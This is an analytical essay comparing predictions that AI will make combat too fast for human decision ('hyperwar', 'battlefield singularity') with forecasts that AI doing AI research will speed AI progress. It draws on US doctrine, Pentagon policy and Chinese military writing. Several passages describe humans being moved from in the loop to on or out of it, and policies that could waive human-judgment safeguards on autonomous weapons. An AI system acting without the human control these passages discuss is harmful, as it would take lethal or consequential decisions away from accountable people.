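# Hyperwar, the Battlefield Singularity and the Intelligence Explosion: Two Claims About Machine Speed

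## Two claims about machine speed

Since the 2010s, military writers in the United States and China have predicted that artificial intelligence (AI) will speed up combat until human minds can no longer follow it. Americans have called the result "hyperwar". A Chinese military writer, Chen Hanghui, wrote of a "battlefield singularity", the point at which human thought falls behind the fighting. AI forecasters argue that once AI systems do AI research, each generation may arrive sooner than the last, leading in the extreme case to runaway improvement, or an "intelligence explosion". The first prediction is about the speed of combat and the second is about the speed of AI development, though they are easily confused because both have machines outpacing people.

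John Allen, a retired Marine general, and Amir Husain illustrated the military prediction in a 2017 short story for the U.S. Naval Institute. Husain founded the AI company SparkCognition, and Allen sat on its board. In the story, a swarm of autonomous weapons attacks an American destroyer after hackers have blinded its sensors and locked its defenses. The sailors free a few of the defensive systems but cannot keep up with weapons that decide and act in "seconds or less", and within minutes the captain orders the crew to abandon ship. Allen and Husain then replay the attack in May 2027 against a destroyer with AI defenses. Software detects the intrusion in microseconds, infers that a physical attack will follow and calls the crew to battle stations within ten seconds. The captain launches the defensive drones with one sweep of the hand, and they then fight the swarm by themselves. The ship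 takes several hits but survives. Afterwards the captain reflects that nearly every step that waited for a human had put the ship at risk.

The forecasters have in mind companies like Anthropic, which makes the AI model Claude. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* reports that by May 2026 Claude was writing more than 80% of the code merged into the company's codebase, and the typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024. Anthropic also tests each new model on the same task, which is to make a small AI training program run as fast as possible without breaking it. In May 2025 the company's model averaged a threefold speed-up, and by April 2026 a newer one reached about 52-fold. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to reach fourfold. Humans still choose which problems to work on and which results to trust, and the company wrote that AI could not yet design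 its own successor unaided.

The eightfold figure overstates the real gain, as Anthropic concedes. Kwa (2026), a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, points out that writing eight times as much code does not produce eight times as much research, because coding is only part of the job. Still, if the new code is as good as the old, a researcher's output more than doubles in every model Kwa tried.

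A researcher in that laboratory can take a week to choose an experiment, and the company may still advance faster than it did a year before, because experiments finish sooner and more of them run at once. The destroyer's captain has to decide in seconds, but the ship's drones do not improve during the battle, whereas the laboratory immediately uses its product to help develop the next version.

### Boyd's loop

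Military writers usually discuss the speed of combat in terms of the OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act), which the US Air Force colonel John Boyd (1927–1997) described. To orient is to fit what one observes to what one already knows and expects. Each action changes the situation, and the cycle starts again. The enemy is running a loop too, and each side tries to act before the other has made sense of the last move. Allen and Husain define hyperwar as conflict in which human decisions are almost absent from this loop, so that a full cycle takes next to no time.

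Boyd valued speed, but he warned that rapidity without harmony and initiative leads to confusion and eventually to chaos. A popular reading of his work says simply that the faster loop wins. General Charles Krulak, whose tribute opens *Colonel John Boyd's Thoughts on Disruption*, credited him with teaching the military about "compressing time, using time as an ally". Boyd's *Organic Design for Command and Control*, a briefing whose last printed version dates from May 1987, approvingly cites Napoleon's remark that he might lose a battle but would never lose a minute. It also calls orientation "the most important part" of the loop, because orientation shapes how people observe, decide and act. The Pentagon usually responded to its command failures, including the disastrous 1980 attempt to rescue American hostages in Iran, with more sensors, more computers and more "fusion centers". Boyd scorned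 that response and looked instead to trust and shared experience among the people involved.

Chuck Spinney, who worked with Boyd in the Air Force and at the Pentagon, gives an example in *Speed versus Quickness* in which the faster side loses. Side B has the faster loop, but side A spends months planting signs that it will attack at point 2, and monitors B closely enough to know that B believes them. When A strikes at point 1 instead, B reacts faster than A could, but rushes to the wrong place. Spinney had the Normandy landings of 1944 in mind. German units had quicker tactical loops than the Allies, but the Allies had invented an army under General Patton to suggest a landing at Calais, and by reading German codes they could check that Hitler believed it. German tanks stayed back long enough for the Allies to secure the beachhead.

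Spinney calls this an extreme case and warns against generalizing from it. He allows that B might recover if A failed to press its advantage. The example proves only that a faster loop *can* lose, which refutes the popular slogan, but pace may still matter a great deal. Boyd's own text also gives the slogan little support. Chet Richards, who drew the loop as a computer graphic for Boyd and publishes Spinney's essay, counted 319 slides that Boyd made before his final briefing. Only five use "OODA loop" as a phrase by itself, and none defines it. Boyd first defined it on paper in the final briefing, finished in January 1996.

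Allen and Husain tell the destroyer story as one about speed, but a good part of the machine's advantage in it is better orientation, which Boyd emphasized. The first ship was losing before the swarm arrived because its crew did not know that hackers had got into its sensors. The second ship is saved first by software that correctly recognizes the intrusion as the start of a larger attack.

### The kill chain

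The kill chain, a simpler idea than the loop, lists the steps a force must complete to strike one target. American doctrine has six: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Sandboxx's *What is a kill chain and why it matters for modern militaries* explains them in order. A force finds a target through intelligence, fixes its exact coordinates and tracks its movements. In the fourth step, "target" has the narrow meaning of choosing a weapon and something to launch it from. The force then engages, usually by firing, and assesses the damage to see whether it must strike again.

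*It's About Time* (Benitez, 2017) gives a timed example from the invasion of Iraq. At about 2 p.m. on April 7, 2003, someone reported Saddam Hussein in a Baghdad neighborhood. The Air Force re-routed a B-1 bomber at 2:48, and by 3 p.m. it had bombed the site. Faster sensing and deciding could have shortened the first 48 minutes. Even if those steps had taken no time, the strike would still have taken up to 12 minutes, so the whole process, from report to strike, could have been at most about five times as fast. The bombs would have hit the same place, only sooner. Saddam Hussein survived the strike, and American troops captured him eight months later.

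### In, on and out of the loop

Human involvement in a weapon's actions is usually described in three ways. A human *in* the loop must approve each action, a human *on* the loop watches a machine that acts by itself and can only veto, and a human *out of* the loop has no part. Human Rights Watch (2013), which had used these terms in a report on "killer robots" the year before, matched them to the Pentagon's, whose directive calls a weapon with a human on the loop a "human-supervised autonomous weapon system". It also counted some supervised weapons as fully autonomous, because their supervisors get so little chance to intervene that they are effectively out of the loop. Speed is an obvious way for this to happen, since a supervisor can't use a veto if the engagement ends before they can respond.

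The answer also depends on where one draws the loop. *Principles into Practice* gives the example of AMRAAM, an American air-to-air missile. The pilot picks up an aircraft on radar, judges it hostile and fires, which puts a human in the loop. The missile then flies to a set volume of space, switches on its own radar, finds the aircraft and works out how to hit it, all without human involvement. The captain in the destroyer story is in the same position as the pilot after that sweep of the hand. DiNapoli (2026) notes in *The End of the Loop* that Anders Fogh Rasmussen, a former NATO secretary general, would count a person who gives only the initial order as out of the loop. On the narrowest reading, guided missiles pushed humans out of the loop decades ago, so anyone who claims that combat will do this has to say which loop they mean.

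### Latency and throughput

"Faster decisions" can mean lower latency, the time one decision takes from start to finish, or higher throughput, the number of decisions a staff makes in an hour.

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps, for example, has used a series of exercises to develop the Maven Smart System, software that picks out possible targets in satellite images and other sensor data and passes them along the chain of command for approval. In *Building the Tech Coalition*, Probasco (2024) found that about 20 people using Maven could match the targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq invasion, which had more than 2,000. Army leaders hoped to go further and make 1,000 decisions an hour, including decisions to dismiss a target. Twenty people working for an hour have 72,000 seconds between them, or 72 seconds per decision. If three of them have to look at every target, each gets 24 seconds. A staff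 of 2,000 making decisions at the same rate could spend two person-hours on each one.

That is a throughput target, which an army can reach by hiring. C4ISRNET reported in 2024 that the corps could complete a single target pass in under a minute. At a full minute per pass, a staff handling one target at a time would manage only 60 an hour, so to reach 1,000 it would need about 17 passes under way at any moment. More people make that possible, but they don't reduce latency, the time each pass takes, just as doubling the first destroyer's crew would not make it sink more slowly.

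Accounts of AI in war often give a throughput figure as proof of speed. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* reports that Maven helped the United States strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the 2026 war in Iran, or about one every 86 seconds. That rate does not measure how long anyone spent on a given target, because people could have been preparing many targets at once.

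### The two theses

The tactical-speed thesis holds that combat decision cycles will become too fast for humans to take part in, so the side that automates more will win. It is mainly a claim about latency, the length of a cycle in minutes, seconds or less, although Allen and Husain also emphasize that machines can make thousands of decisions at once. Even if cycles do become that fast, it does not follow that the side that automates more will win. Air defense, for example, could become too fast for humans while ammunition, deception or political will continued to decide wars.

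The research-speed thesis holds that AI doing AI research will accelerate AI progress, perhaps sharply. Speed here is the rate of progress, meaning how much more capable the best AI becomes in a month or a year. METR's *Forecasting the Impacts of AI R&D Acceleration* gives the strong form, in which many years of progress at the current rate happen in months. It attributes that prediction to "some economic models", and the prediction depends heavily on the choice of growth model.

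METR has already estimated this rate for one company. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports METR's finding that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times, and that AI's own share in the research probably accounts for most of the gain. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, so outsiders cannot check much of the basis for the estimate. At twice the rate, a year's worth of progress takes six months. If the rate then stayed there, AI research would have had a large one-time boost, but an intelligence explosion requires the rate to keep climbing, with each gain bringing the next one sooner.

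Either thesis could be true without the other. If AI research stalled tomorrow, militaries could still build existing software into weapons that fight too fast for a human to follow. And AI could improve explosively in a few data centers while officers still had to approve every air strike.

The serving officers, war-college teachers, defense officials, think-tank analysts and security scholars who have taken up these claims do not all agree. DiNapoli, a US Army lawyer, collects some of their statements about keeping humans in the loop. General Terrence O'Shaughnessy, then head of the North American air defense command, told senators in 2020 that the military had to move from humans in the loop to humans on it, to act "at the speed of relevance", though he reserved the key ethical decisions for people. A year later Colonel Marc Pelini, who worked on defenses against small drones, told reporters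 that his side had no authority to take the human out of the loop. Craig Martell, the Pentagon's chief AI officer, said in 2024 that he no longer thought it possible to keep a human in the loop for every autonomous decision. The British air marshal Brian Burridge, writing about an earlier generation of drones, had insisted that the commander and the analyst must stay in it. DiNapoli wants the Pentagon to stop talking about loops and ask how much control people really have over the choice of targets.

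## American predictions of combat faster than human decision

Thomas Adams, a retired Army officer, made much the same prediction sixteen years before Allen and Husain. His *Future Warfare and the Decline of Human Decisionmaking* (2001) appeared in *Parameters*, the Army War College's quarterly, which reprinted it in 2011. Adams borrowed the term "human space" from Robert Bunker for the part of a battle that people can take in with their senses. Nearly all war had been fought there, with soldiers throwing or, after gunpowder, shooting things at enemies they could see or hear. Radar began to change this by letting crews fire at a green smudge on a screen. By 2001 the Navy's Phalanx gun could detect an incoming missile, evaluate it, shoot at it and check for a kill on its own.

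Adams blamed the loss of human control mainly on automated information systems. He expected that software would soon search for targets, analyze them and help decide whether to attack, and he said that letting it make the decision itself was "a matter of programming". Computers were still far from their theoretical limits, and Adams imagined molecular ones the size of a grain of salt. Weapons would therefore become "too fast, too small, too numerous" for people to direct. A human would remain as a kind of safety device in case the system broke down. Adams thought technology would replace soldiers, although the Joint Chiefs of Staff insisted that it could equip them but never replace them. He thought the country might not like this result but probably could not avoid it.

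The phrase "a matter of programming" understates the difficulty. Turning a recommendation into a shot takes little code, but the software of 2001 was far from able to tell a tank from a bus in smoke while an enemy tried to fool the sensor, and smaller processors did not guarantee that it ever would. The technology site Mind Matters (2023), commenting on an update to the Pentagon's policy on autonomous weapons, offered the rule "keep it simple", because an autonomous machine becomes harder to trust as the number of situations it may meet grows. Its simple example was the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that can find and attack radars with no human oversight. Adams expected machines to take over because the battlefield would be too complex for people, but by this rule that complexity would also make the machines harder to trust.

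Adams also cited congressional spending. In mid-2000 the Senate Armed Services Committee added $246.3 million to speed up work on unmanned combat systems. It wanted a third of deep-strike aircraft to be unmanned within ten years and a third of ground combat vehicles within fifteen. The United States missed both goals. Even meeting them would have been weak evidence that combat was becoming too fast for human decision, because an unmanned vehicle may still have a remote pilot. Paul Mann's *Aviation Week* article about Adams, which I. M. Esperto (2001) copied to a pilots' forum, confused unmanned weapons with autonomous ones. Its headline described President George W. Bush as foreseeing a long future for autonomous weapons, but Bush had praised the Predator drone, which people flew from the ground, and asked for more *unmanned* vehicles.

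*In the Loop?* (Singer, 2009), a Brookings Institution essay that quotes Adams, gave a more convincing account of how humans lose control. Peter Singer, who had spent several years interviewing roboticists and drone crews, described a series of exceptions to human control, each of them reasonable. The military saves no personnel if each robot needs its own operator, so one operator has to supervise several robots that mostly steer themselves. (Researchers had found that controlling two drones instead of one cut performance by about half.) An enemy can jam the radio link, so a robot must be allowed to keep fighting when the link fails. A sniper can escape while a human decides whether to shoot back, so the robot should return fire on its own. Nobody in this account decides to take humans out of the loop, and only the sniper exception arises because humans react too slowly.

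Singer's main historical case is the cruiser *Vincennes*, which shot down Iran Air Flight 655 over the Persian Gulf in July 1988, killing all 290 people on board. The ship's Aegis defense system was in the least autonomous of its four modes, so the crew had to authorize the shot. Singer argues that they trusted the computer, which had marked the airliner as a likely fighter, over data that pointed to a civilian plane. The Navy's investigation found instead that Aegis had correctly tracked the airliner climbing, but crew members under stress reported that it was descending. Human authorization did not save the plane in either account, but only in Singer's did the computer effectively make the decision. Singer's second case fits the tactical-speed thesis better. In 2003, American Patriot batteries in Iraq classified two allied aircraft as enemy rockets, and the crews, who had a few seconds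 to decide, did not override the classification.

### "Hyperwar" before AI

The word "hyperwar" is older than Allen and Husain's use of it. In the Second World War, they write, it referred to a war with many theaters at once. After the Gulf War of 1991, American air-power theorists used it again for a kind of bombing, which Colonel Richard Szafranski of the Air Force explained in a 1995 chapter of Schneider and Grinter's *Battlefield of the Future*. A "parallel" attack strikes a country's vital parts, such as its leaders, power supply, transport and forces, together instead of working inward from the front line. It becomes hyperwar when the blows land at nearly the same time. John Warden, the leading theorist of the method, pointed out in the same book that the coalition had hit more than a hundred key targets in Iraq within minutes. In the first 24 hours it hit three times as many targets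 as the American Eighth Air Force had hit in Germany in all of 1943.

Planners had spent months choosing those targets. The length of that planning made no difference to Iraq, which could not respond because everything broke at once. This older hyperwar had very long latency followed by very high throughput.

Szafranski doubted even that. The coalition had to suppress Iraq's air defenses first, so the attacks looked simultaneous only by comparison with older wars. American nuclear war plans had followed the same logic for decades. Parallel attack would do little against insurgents and terrorists, who offer few fixed targets. It would also get harder against states as commanders moved from a few mainframes to thousands of laptops.

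Allen and Husain kept the idea of simultaneous blows and added the claim that people no longer take part in the decisions. That claim also predates Adams. In 1993 the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who later popularized the idea of a technological singularity, predicted that weapons would interact too fast for human reflexes to decide an engagement. His *May the Smartest Machine Win* (1993) starts from Moore's law, the steady exponential growth of computing power, and treats faster combat as one result of accelerating technological progress. It is one of the few texts that discuss both kinds of speed.

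### Four effects of removing humans

Between the two versions of the destroyer battle, Allen and Husain's U.S. Naval Institute article describes four effects they expect from machine decisions.

They call the first "infinite" command capacity. People decide slowly, one thing at a time, and they get tired. Software does not tire, and an army can copy it onto cheap hardware as often as it likes, so the army never runs short of decision-makers. As evidence about fatigue, they cite a finding that hungry judges decide appeals wrongly, which they attribute to the psychologist Daniel Kahneman. Kahneman popularized the finding, but it comes from a study of Israeli parole hearings, which other researchers have disputed because the cases did not come up in random order. The general point about fatigue hardly depends on that study. But copying a decision-maker produces more decisions, not better ones,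 and every copy has the same blind spots.

The second effect is concurrency, meaning many actions at once in perfect coordination. A small force can beat a larger one if it concentrates where the enemy cannot send help in time. To do this, it must work out how the enemy could reinforce or resupply a place under many contingencies, then move everything there together. Allen and Husain think machines could do this almost instantly, strike, disperse, and repeat the process elsewhere until the larger force disintegrated.

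Third, logistics would become simpler. A robot needs energy and ammunition but no food, and nobody has to send a medical team to evacuate it when it is hit. More of the force could therefore fight instead of handling supply.

The last effect is instant retraining. Allen and Husain were thinking of reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error and which had recently produced programs that beat the best human players of Go. Once one machine has learned a skill, every similar machine can have it. An aircraft trained to attack air defenses becomes an expert dogfighter when someone loads a different neural network, and if the aircraft is lost, the software that flew it remains as a file.

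The article supports these claims with analogies (Go, self-driving cars, the German Blitzkrieg) and with the two battles, but it reports no trial or wargame. The comparison between the battles is also a poor test of speed, because the second ship has more than faster decisions. It carries "antiswarm batteries", which are flights of defensive drones that the first ship is not shown using. It also has software that runs damage control and a harness on every sailor that reports heart rate and breathing. Even with perfect reflexes, the first crew would still have lacked the drones. Before the attack, the captain of the second ship also gets wide authority to engage because the threat level has gone up. A human made that decision in time, and the battle would have gone badly without it.

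The article's author notes show that both men had a commercial interest through SparkCognition. The article ends by urging the United States to make "strategic investments" to prepare for hyperwar. None of this makes the forecast wrong, but readers should want more support for it than a story, because the men telling it sell what they recommend.

Four years later, Husain (2021) described machine command more concretely in *AI is Shaping the Future of War*. The battlefield is divided into a grid, and sensors identify what each side has in every cell. Software then calculates the balance of forces in each cell over a given period, counting whatever can reach the cell in that time, so a hypersonic missile counts over a much wider area than a tank. The software looks for the plan that does the most damage for the least movement and loss, and it can get better at the calculation by playing against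 itself millions of times. Surely no human commander could keep up with thousands of cells changing at once, but the scheme assumes that the sensors have correctly identified what is in each cell. An enemy would work hardest to corrupt that identification, and the first destroyer in Husain's story was lost because its sensors had been corrupted.

### What can be checked

Few of these predictions carry a date. The first battle, in which a swarm cripples an American destroyer, was set on January 2, 2018. It did not happen, but the date was only months after the article came out, and the battle was plainly an illustration. The second is set on May 28, 2027, almost six months away as of December 2026. *Unmanned Effects: Taking the Human Out of the Loop*, a 2005 report by the Pentagon's Joint Forces Command that Singer cites, was bolder. It suggested that autonomous robots would be normal on the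 battlefield within 20 years. By 2025 drones were widespread over Ukraine, but people still flew most of them, so the report was about right on robots and at least early on autonomy.

The claim about logistics has no date, but experience so far goes against it. Although unmanned forces spare lives, drone units in Ukraine still need pilots, technicians, workshops and a constant supply of batteries and replacement aircraft. The claim about retraining is more plausible, since copying a trained network takes seconds. The owner still has to test each time whether the copy works on a different aircraft with different sensors, or against an enemy who has changed tactics.

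The central prediction was that human decisions would be almost absent from the loop. By late 2026, no war as a whole had been fought that way. In the 2026 strikes on Iran, software sped up the flow of targets to human staffs. Some close defenses do work as Allen and Husain describe, but they did so long before 2017. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, traces American automation back to a torpedo that homed in on the sound of German U-boats in May 1943 (CNAS 2021). Kamikaze raids off Okinawa in 1945, an early case of attacks arriving faster than crews could handle, then pushed the Navy to automate its air defenses.

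Husain sees a much better record. By 2021, he wrote, most of the scenarios in his and Allen's book on hyperwar had "already come to pass". In one scenario, drones attacked oil installations, and in 2019 drones and missiles hit the Saudi oil plant at Abqaiq. In another, old aircraft were turned into drones, as China has done with its J-6 and J-7 fighters. These were good guesses about weapons, but they are weak evidence about decisions, because a drone can fly to a fixed oil plant on a route that a person planned the day before. Husain points out that the Turkish TB2 drones in his survey of recent developments had remote pilots, possibly hundreds of miles away. Cheap unmanned aircraft have spread about as fast as he expected, but people have been flying them for most of that time.

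Other claims are compatible with any result. Husain writes that in air combat "AI eventually wins", but he sets no deadline, so no defeat could disprove it. Allen and Husain expected the "decisive edge" to go to the side that made more autonomous decisions, and more of them at once. They gave no way to measure this before a battle, so an observer could always conclude afterwards that the winner had made more. They also called hyperwar a revolution in human affairs, which may turn out to be right, but nobody can say what would show it to be wrong.

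### From prediction to policy

The idea still spread quickly. The Economist (2018) wrote that combat might become too fast for humans to keep up. Professional military journals also took up the word "hyperwar". *Automation and the Future of Command and Control*, in a Marine Corps University journal, sets Allen and Husain's definition beside the Marines' own doctrine, which holds that a military decision is more than a mathematical computation because it takes creativity and a grasp of the situation that come from experience. Zweibelson (2023), writing for the same university, observed that people had remained the sole decision-makers through the arrival of the stirrup, the gun and the atomic bomb, but that advanced AI, probably general AI that matches people at everything, might be the first technology to displace them from that role.

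The National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which Congress created in 2018 and former Google chief Eric Schmidt led, gave the idea official standing in its final report of March 2021. It warned that people could not defend against drone swarms, missiles or cyberattacks moving at machine speeds without help from AI. This claim is weaker than the tactical-speed thesis, because people who cannot keep up unaided may keep up with good software, just as a pilot with radar can fight an aircraft too far away to see. The commission also wanted the United States to affirm that only humans may authorize the use of nuclear weapons, and it worried that automated systems on opposing sides could escalate a crisis by accident. It opposed a ban on autonomous weapons because it held that commanders could lawfully use properly tested ones.

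Two Army War College professors went further in September 2024, in a three-part series on what they called empowered military AI. Andrew Hill, who teaches strategic management, and Stephen Gerras, a behavioral scientist and retired colonel, argued against the belief that war will always need human intuition. On War Room's *Beyond Intuition*, a podcast of the college's online journal, one of them called that belief "a dangerous assumption that is unjustified by the facts" and said that biology has no inherent advantage over technology. In a second episode, Better Peace's *Beyond Intuition*, they discussed the use of lethal force and the bottlenecks that human intervention can create.

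Hill and Gerras's argument does not really depend on speed. If a machine made better strategic decisions than a general, a government would have reason to listen to it even with a month to decide. Their argument therefore threatens the human role in slower decisions, which the tactical-speed thesis leaves to people. It also needs more evidence, because people's poor intuition in some settings does not show that a particular machine does better there. Someone would have to test the two side by side. An article in Military Strategy Magazine expresses doubt that current language models are ready for planning at the higher levels of war, citing experiments with an Army staff at Hill and Gerras's college.

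Hill and Gerras (2024) end the series by treating the rise of empowered military AI as inevitable and asking the United States to prepare for it, above all through "robust and intelligent" arms control. These positions are consistent, since nuclear weapons also spread and treaties still limited how many there were and where governments could test them. Husain, by contrast, scorned people who thought anyone could ban fully autonomous systems.

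### "Speed wins"

In January 2026 the Department of War, as the Defense Department now calls itself, ordered its leaders to put speed first in military AI. Holland & Knight's *Department of War's Artificial Intelligence-First Agenda* (2026), a law firm's briefing for contractors, describes three coordinated memoranda of January 9 and a speech by Secretary Pete Hegseth three days later. In the most important memorandum, the AI strategy of the Department of War (2026), Hegseth tells the department's leaders that military AI will be a race for the foreseeable future and "therefore speed wins". He says they must accept that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect ...".

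Hegseth's strategy is mostly about adopting AI faster. The armed forces must have the newest commercial models within 30 days of their public release. Seven "pace-setting projects" must each give a first demonstration within six months and report monthly on their progress, including deployment speed and operational cycle time. One of them, Open Arsenal, is supposed to turn intelligence into weapons "in hours not years". The project closest to hyperwar is Agent Network, which will develop AI agents to help manage battles, "from campaign planning to kill chain execution". Hegseth still describes its purpose as decision support, and nowhere predicts that people will be unable to follow the fighting. Both supporters and critics of the tactical-speed thesis could agree with the whole strategy, since a critic might still think the Pentagon buys software too slowly.

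In AI research, "alignment" means that a system reliably pursues what its makers and users intend. Hegseth does not define the word, and the strategy gives no estimate of either of the two risks it compares, so the conclusion depends on the idea of a race. Being late is a disadvantage in a race, but the right balance between the risks must differ from one use to another. A single sentence covers both GenAI.mil, which gives some three million staff a chatbot, and agents that work on the kill chain. A chatbot that misreads an instruction produces a bad memo, while the same mistake in a targeting system could kill people and might set adoption back by years if commanders stopped trusting the software.

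Critics focused on how the department would measure success. Inkstick's *The Pentagon's AI Surge Is a Reckless, Unviable Defense Strategy* argues that the strategy rewards fast adoption over reliability and performance. That is a little unfair, since Hegseth also orders measures of each system's effect on the mission and wants criteria for robust experiments. But the strategy lists test, evaluation and certification among the "blockers" to eliminate, and projects must report on speed every month.

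The armed services have acted on it. According to The Decoder's *The Pentagon's new AI playbook treats slow adoption as a bigger risk*, the Navy copied the trade-off between speed and alignment into its own AI strategy. GenAI.mil grew from 80,000 daily users at its launch in December 2025 to 1.5 million in June 2026. Those users do everything from office chores to combat operations, so the growth is evidence of fast adoption but very little evidence of how fast combat has become.

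### Human judgment over force

Pentagon policy on weapons has never gone as far as the tactical-speed thesis. Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023, requires that autonomous weapons let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The 2023 version was in force when Hegseth issued the strategy. The directive does not require a human in the loop. The appropriate level of judgment depends on the weapon and the setting, and a commander who understands the system's limits can exercise that judgment early, when deciding to switch it on. Senior officials must approve many autonomous weapons twice, before development and again before fielding, though the deputy secretary can waive the review in cases of urgent military need.

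Weapons under human supervision are exempt from that review if they defend a crewed ship or a base against attacks that come very fast or in overwhelming numbers, provided that they shoot at objects and not at people. The Pentagon had thus conceded, years before *On Hyperwar*, that close defense can be too fast for a person to approve each shot. Most of the drones on Allen and Husain's second destroyer would probably qualify, but the ones that fly out to meet the swarm at long range are harder to describe as local defense.

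Human supervision may also provide less control than it seems to. The National Defense University published Annett and Giordano's *Artificial Intelligence and a Reconfiguration of Military Power* (2026) eleven days after the strategy. According to a summary in Small Wars Journal, they argue that AI systems shape a commander's decision by determining which data count as valuable and then presenting options, even when a person makes the decision. Annett and Giordano want doctrine to spell out how much authority such systems have and to keep commanders accountable. If Singer is right about the *Vincennes*, a symbol on a screen was enough to cause the same problem for its crew in 1988.

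Hegseth's strategy does not mention Directive 3000.09, but three of its orders could affect the directive. The department's digital and AI office must bring all existing AI policy into line with the strategy. A monthly "Barrier Removal Board" may waive requirements that do not come from statute, and on a literal reading it could waive parts of the directive, which is department policy. Contracts for AI services must permit "any lawful use", and no American statute requires a person to approve each target that a conventional weapon picks. If the department relaxed its own safeguards, suppliers could therefore not use their contract terms to require that approval. Congress has not required the department to keep the directive, only to report any change to it within 30 days.

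## Chinese military writing on a battlefield singularity

The idea of a battlefield singularity comes from an article that Chen Hanghui of the Nanjing Army Command College published on the website China Military Online on March 18, 2016. Three days earlier, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo had finished beating the South Korean champion Lee Sedol at the board game Go. Chen predicted that AI, together with closer links between humans and machines, would make combat faster and faster until it reached a "singularity". He wrote that the human brain would no longer be able to handle the changing situation and "must give up most of the decision-making power to highly intelligent machines", as translated by Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, in *Hyperwar*, an excerpt from his book *Four Battlegrounds*.

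Chen wrote "most", not "all". Elsa Kania, an American analyst of Chinese military technology, summarized the rest of the article in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), a report for the Center for a New American Security. In her summary, commanders would stop taking part in each combat decision but would keep ultimate authority, like a human on the loop. Machines would do most of the fighting, while people planned, administered and commanded. This leaves people more to do than hyperwar does, but it is hard to see how it would work once the fighting had started, because a commander who cannot follow a battle has little basis for a veto. Such a commander could still choose the war's aims beforehand, but might not know when to stop. Scharre worries about this too, though he thinks a loss of control on that scale is unlikely in the near or middle term.

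Kania had presented the idea to American readers a few months earlier, in The Strategy Bridge's *数字化* ("digitalization"). Both times she attributed it to "certain PLA thinkers", meaning writers in the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's military, but she cited only one article for it, by Chen, a teacher at an army college. Other officers may well have agreed with Chen. Kania also found PLA writers openly discussing whether future war might require taking humans out of the loop, though she added in a footnote that they were unlikely to have reached a consensus.

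### Intelligentized warfare

The PLA calls the kind of war that Chen described "intelligentized warfare" and treats it as the third stage of modern war. In the first stage, mechanized warfare, machines replaced human strength. From the 1990s, "informatized" warfare linked those machines in networks, and winning came to depend mainly on gathering information and denying it to the enemy. In the intelligentized stage, AI takes over some of the work that earlier computers only helped people do. Xi Jinping made this an official goal on October 18, 2017, when he told the Communist Party's congress that the PLA would "accelerate the development of military intelligentization".

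Intelligentized war is an official goal, but CSET's *China's Military AI Roadblocks*, from a research center at Georgetown University, points out that the PLA has released no official guidance on how it would fight such a war and has kept its definitions vague on purpose. Some Chinese scholars doubt that AI brings a new stage of war. Jia and Wang (2020), in *人工智能技术对战争形态的影响及其战略意义* (on AI's influence on the form of war), agree that AI speeds up Boyd's loop. But they regard current AI as a tool that processes data by definite rules, and they expect it to produce a better informatized war, fought by more intelligent units. Both men work at civilian universities in Beijing, where they may be freer to question a military slogan.

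The PLA's version of AI warfare emphasizes command decisions, partly because of AlphaGo. Leading strategists held seminars on its match with Lee, and one commentary compared the board to a battlefield and the player to a commander. In August 2016 the PLA's Joint Staff Department cited AlphaGo's victory when it called for AI to support operational command and planning. But Go is a poor guide to the speed of war because the players take turns and both can see the whole board. AlphaGo won by choosing better moves, so the match provided evidence about the quality of machine decisions but almost none about tempo.

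The projects Kania found were advisory. Liu Zhong, an engineer at the National University of Defense Technology, had worked since 2006 on software that the Chinese press called an "external brain" for commanders. Some units had received a version by December 2015, at least for trials, though Kania could not find out how much it did. Major General Hu Xiaofeng of the PLA's National Defense University closely studied Deep Green, a Pentagon research program of the 2000s that was supposed to generate candidate plans for a commander and predict how each would turn out.

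Kania thought that the PLA's habits of command could move it toward autonomy or away from it. Its senior officers are reluctant to delegate, and they have used information technology to bypass intermediate commanders and direct small units themselves. Leaders who distrust their subordinates might prefer software, or they might distrust that too. The Party also has reason to be cautious, since in 2017 the Chinese company Tencent shut down two chatbots after they called the Party corrupt and incompetent. Kania considered an early move to full autonomy unlikely.

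Masafumi Iida, a researcher at the Japanese defense ministry's institute, reached a similar view of what PLA writers wanted. His *人民解放軍から見た人工知能の軍事に対するインパクト* (2020), on AI's military impact as the PLA sees it, describes how they expected people to withdraw from the front to the rear while unmanned weapons did most of the fighting. Humans would make the strategic decisions and command campaigns, with AI and commanders each making up for the other's weaknesses.

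### CNA's survey of 52 articles

In *The PLA and Intelligent Warfare*, Pollpeter and Kerrigan (2021) of CNA, an American defense research organization, tried to find out how common such opinions were. They searched Chinese media published between the day of Xi's speech and December 1, 2020, for the terms "military intelligentization" and "intelligent warfare", and coded the 52 articles they found by theme. The articles came from six outlets with ties to the Party, the government or the military, with 69% from the *PLA Daily*, the military's official newspaper. More than a quarter of the 52 had authors from the Academy of Military Sciences, the PLA's highest research institute. Chen's article was too early to be included.

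Teamwork between humans and machines came up in 34 of the 52. Most of the writers expected people to stay in command, above all at the strategic level, and to exert only limited control over machines in tactical fighting. Some cited Marxist and Maoist teaching, in which people are always the decisive factor in war. Others argued on practical grounds that war aims to influence a human enemy, and that people are more inventive than machines and better at spotting the weak points of an enemy's AI. One writer warned that complete autonomy would be "a disaster for the whole human race". Two others were willing to give machines much more control. In their scheme, people would deploy the forces, assign the missions and define success, and the weapons would then scout, strike and assess the damage by themselves.

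A minority expected machines to displace people eventually, because war would become too fast and complicated for humans. One of them, Dong Jianmin, wrote in June 2019, much as Chen had, that the human brain would no longer be able to process the battlefield quickly enough, but Dong still kept humans in the chain of command. Another, Li Minghai, cited AlphaGo and concluded that AI would take people "out of the loop".

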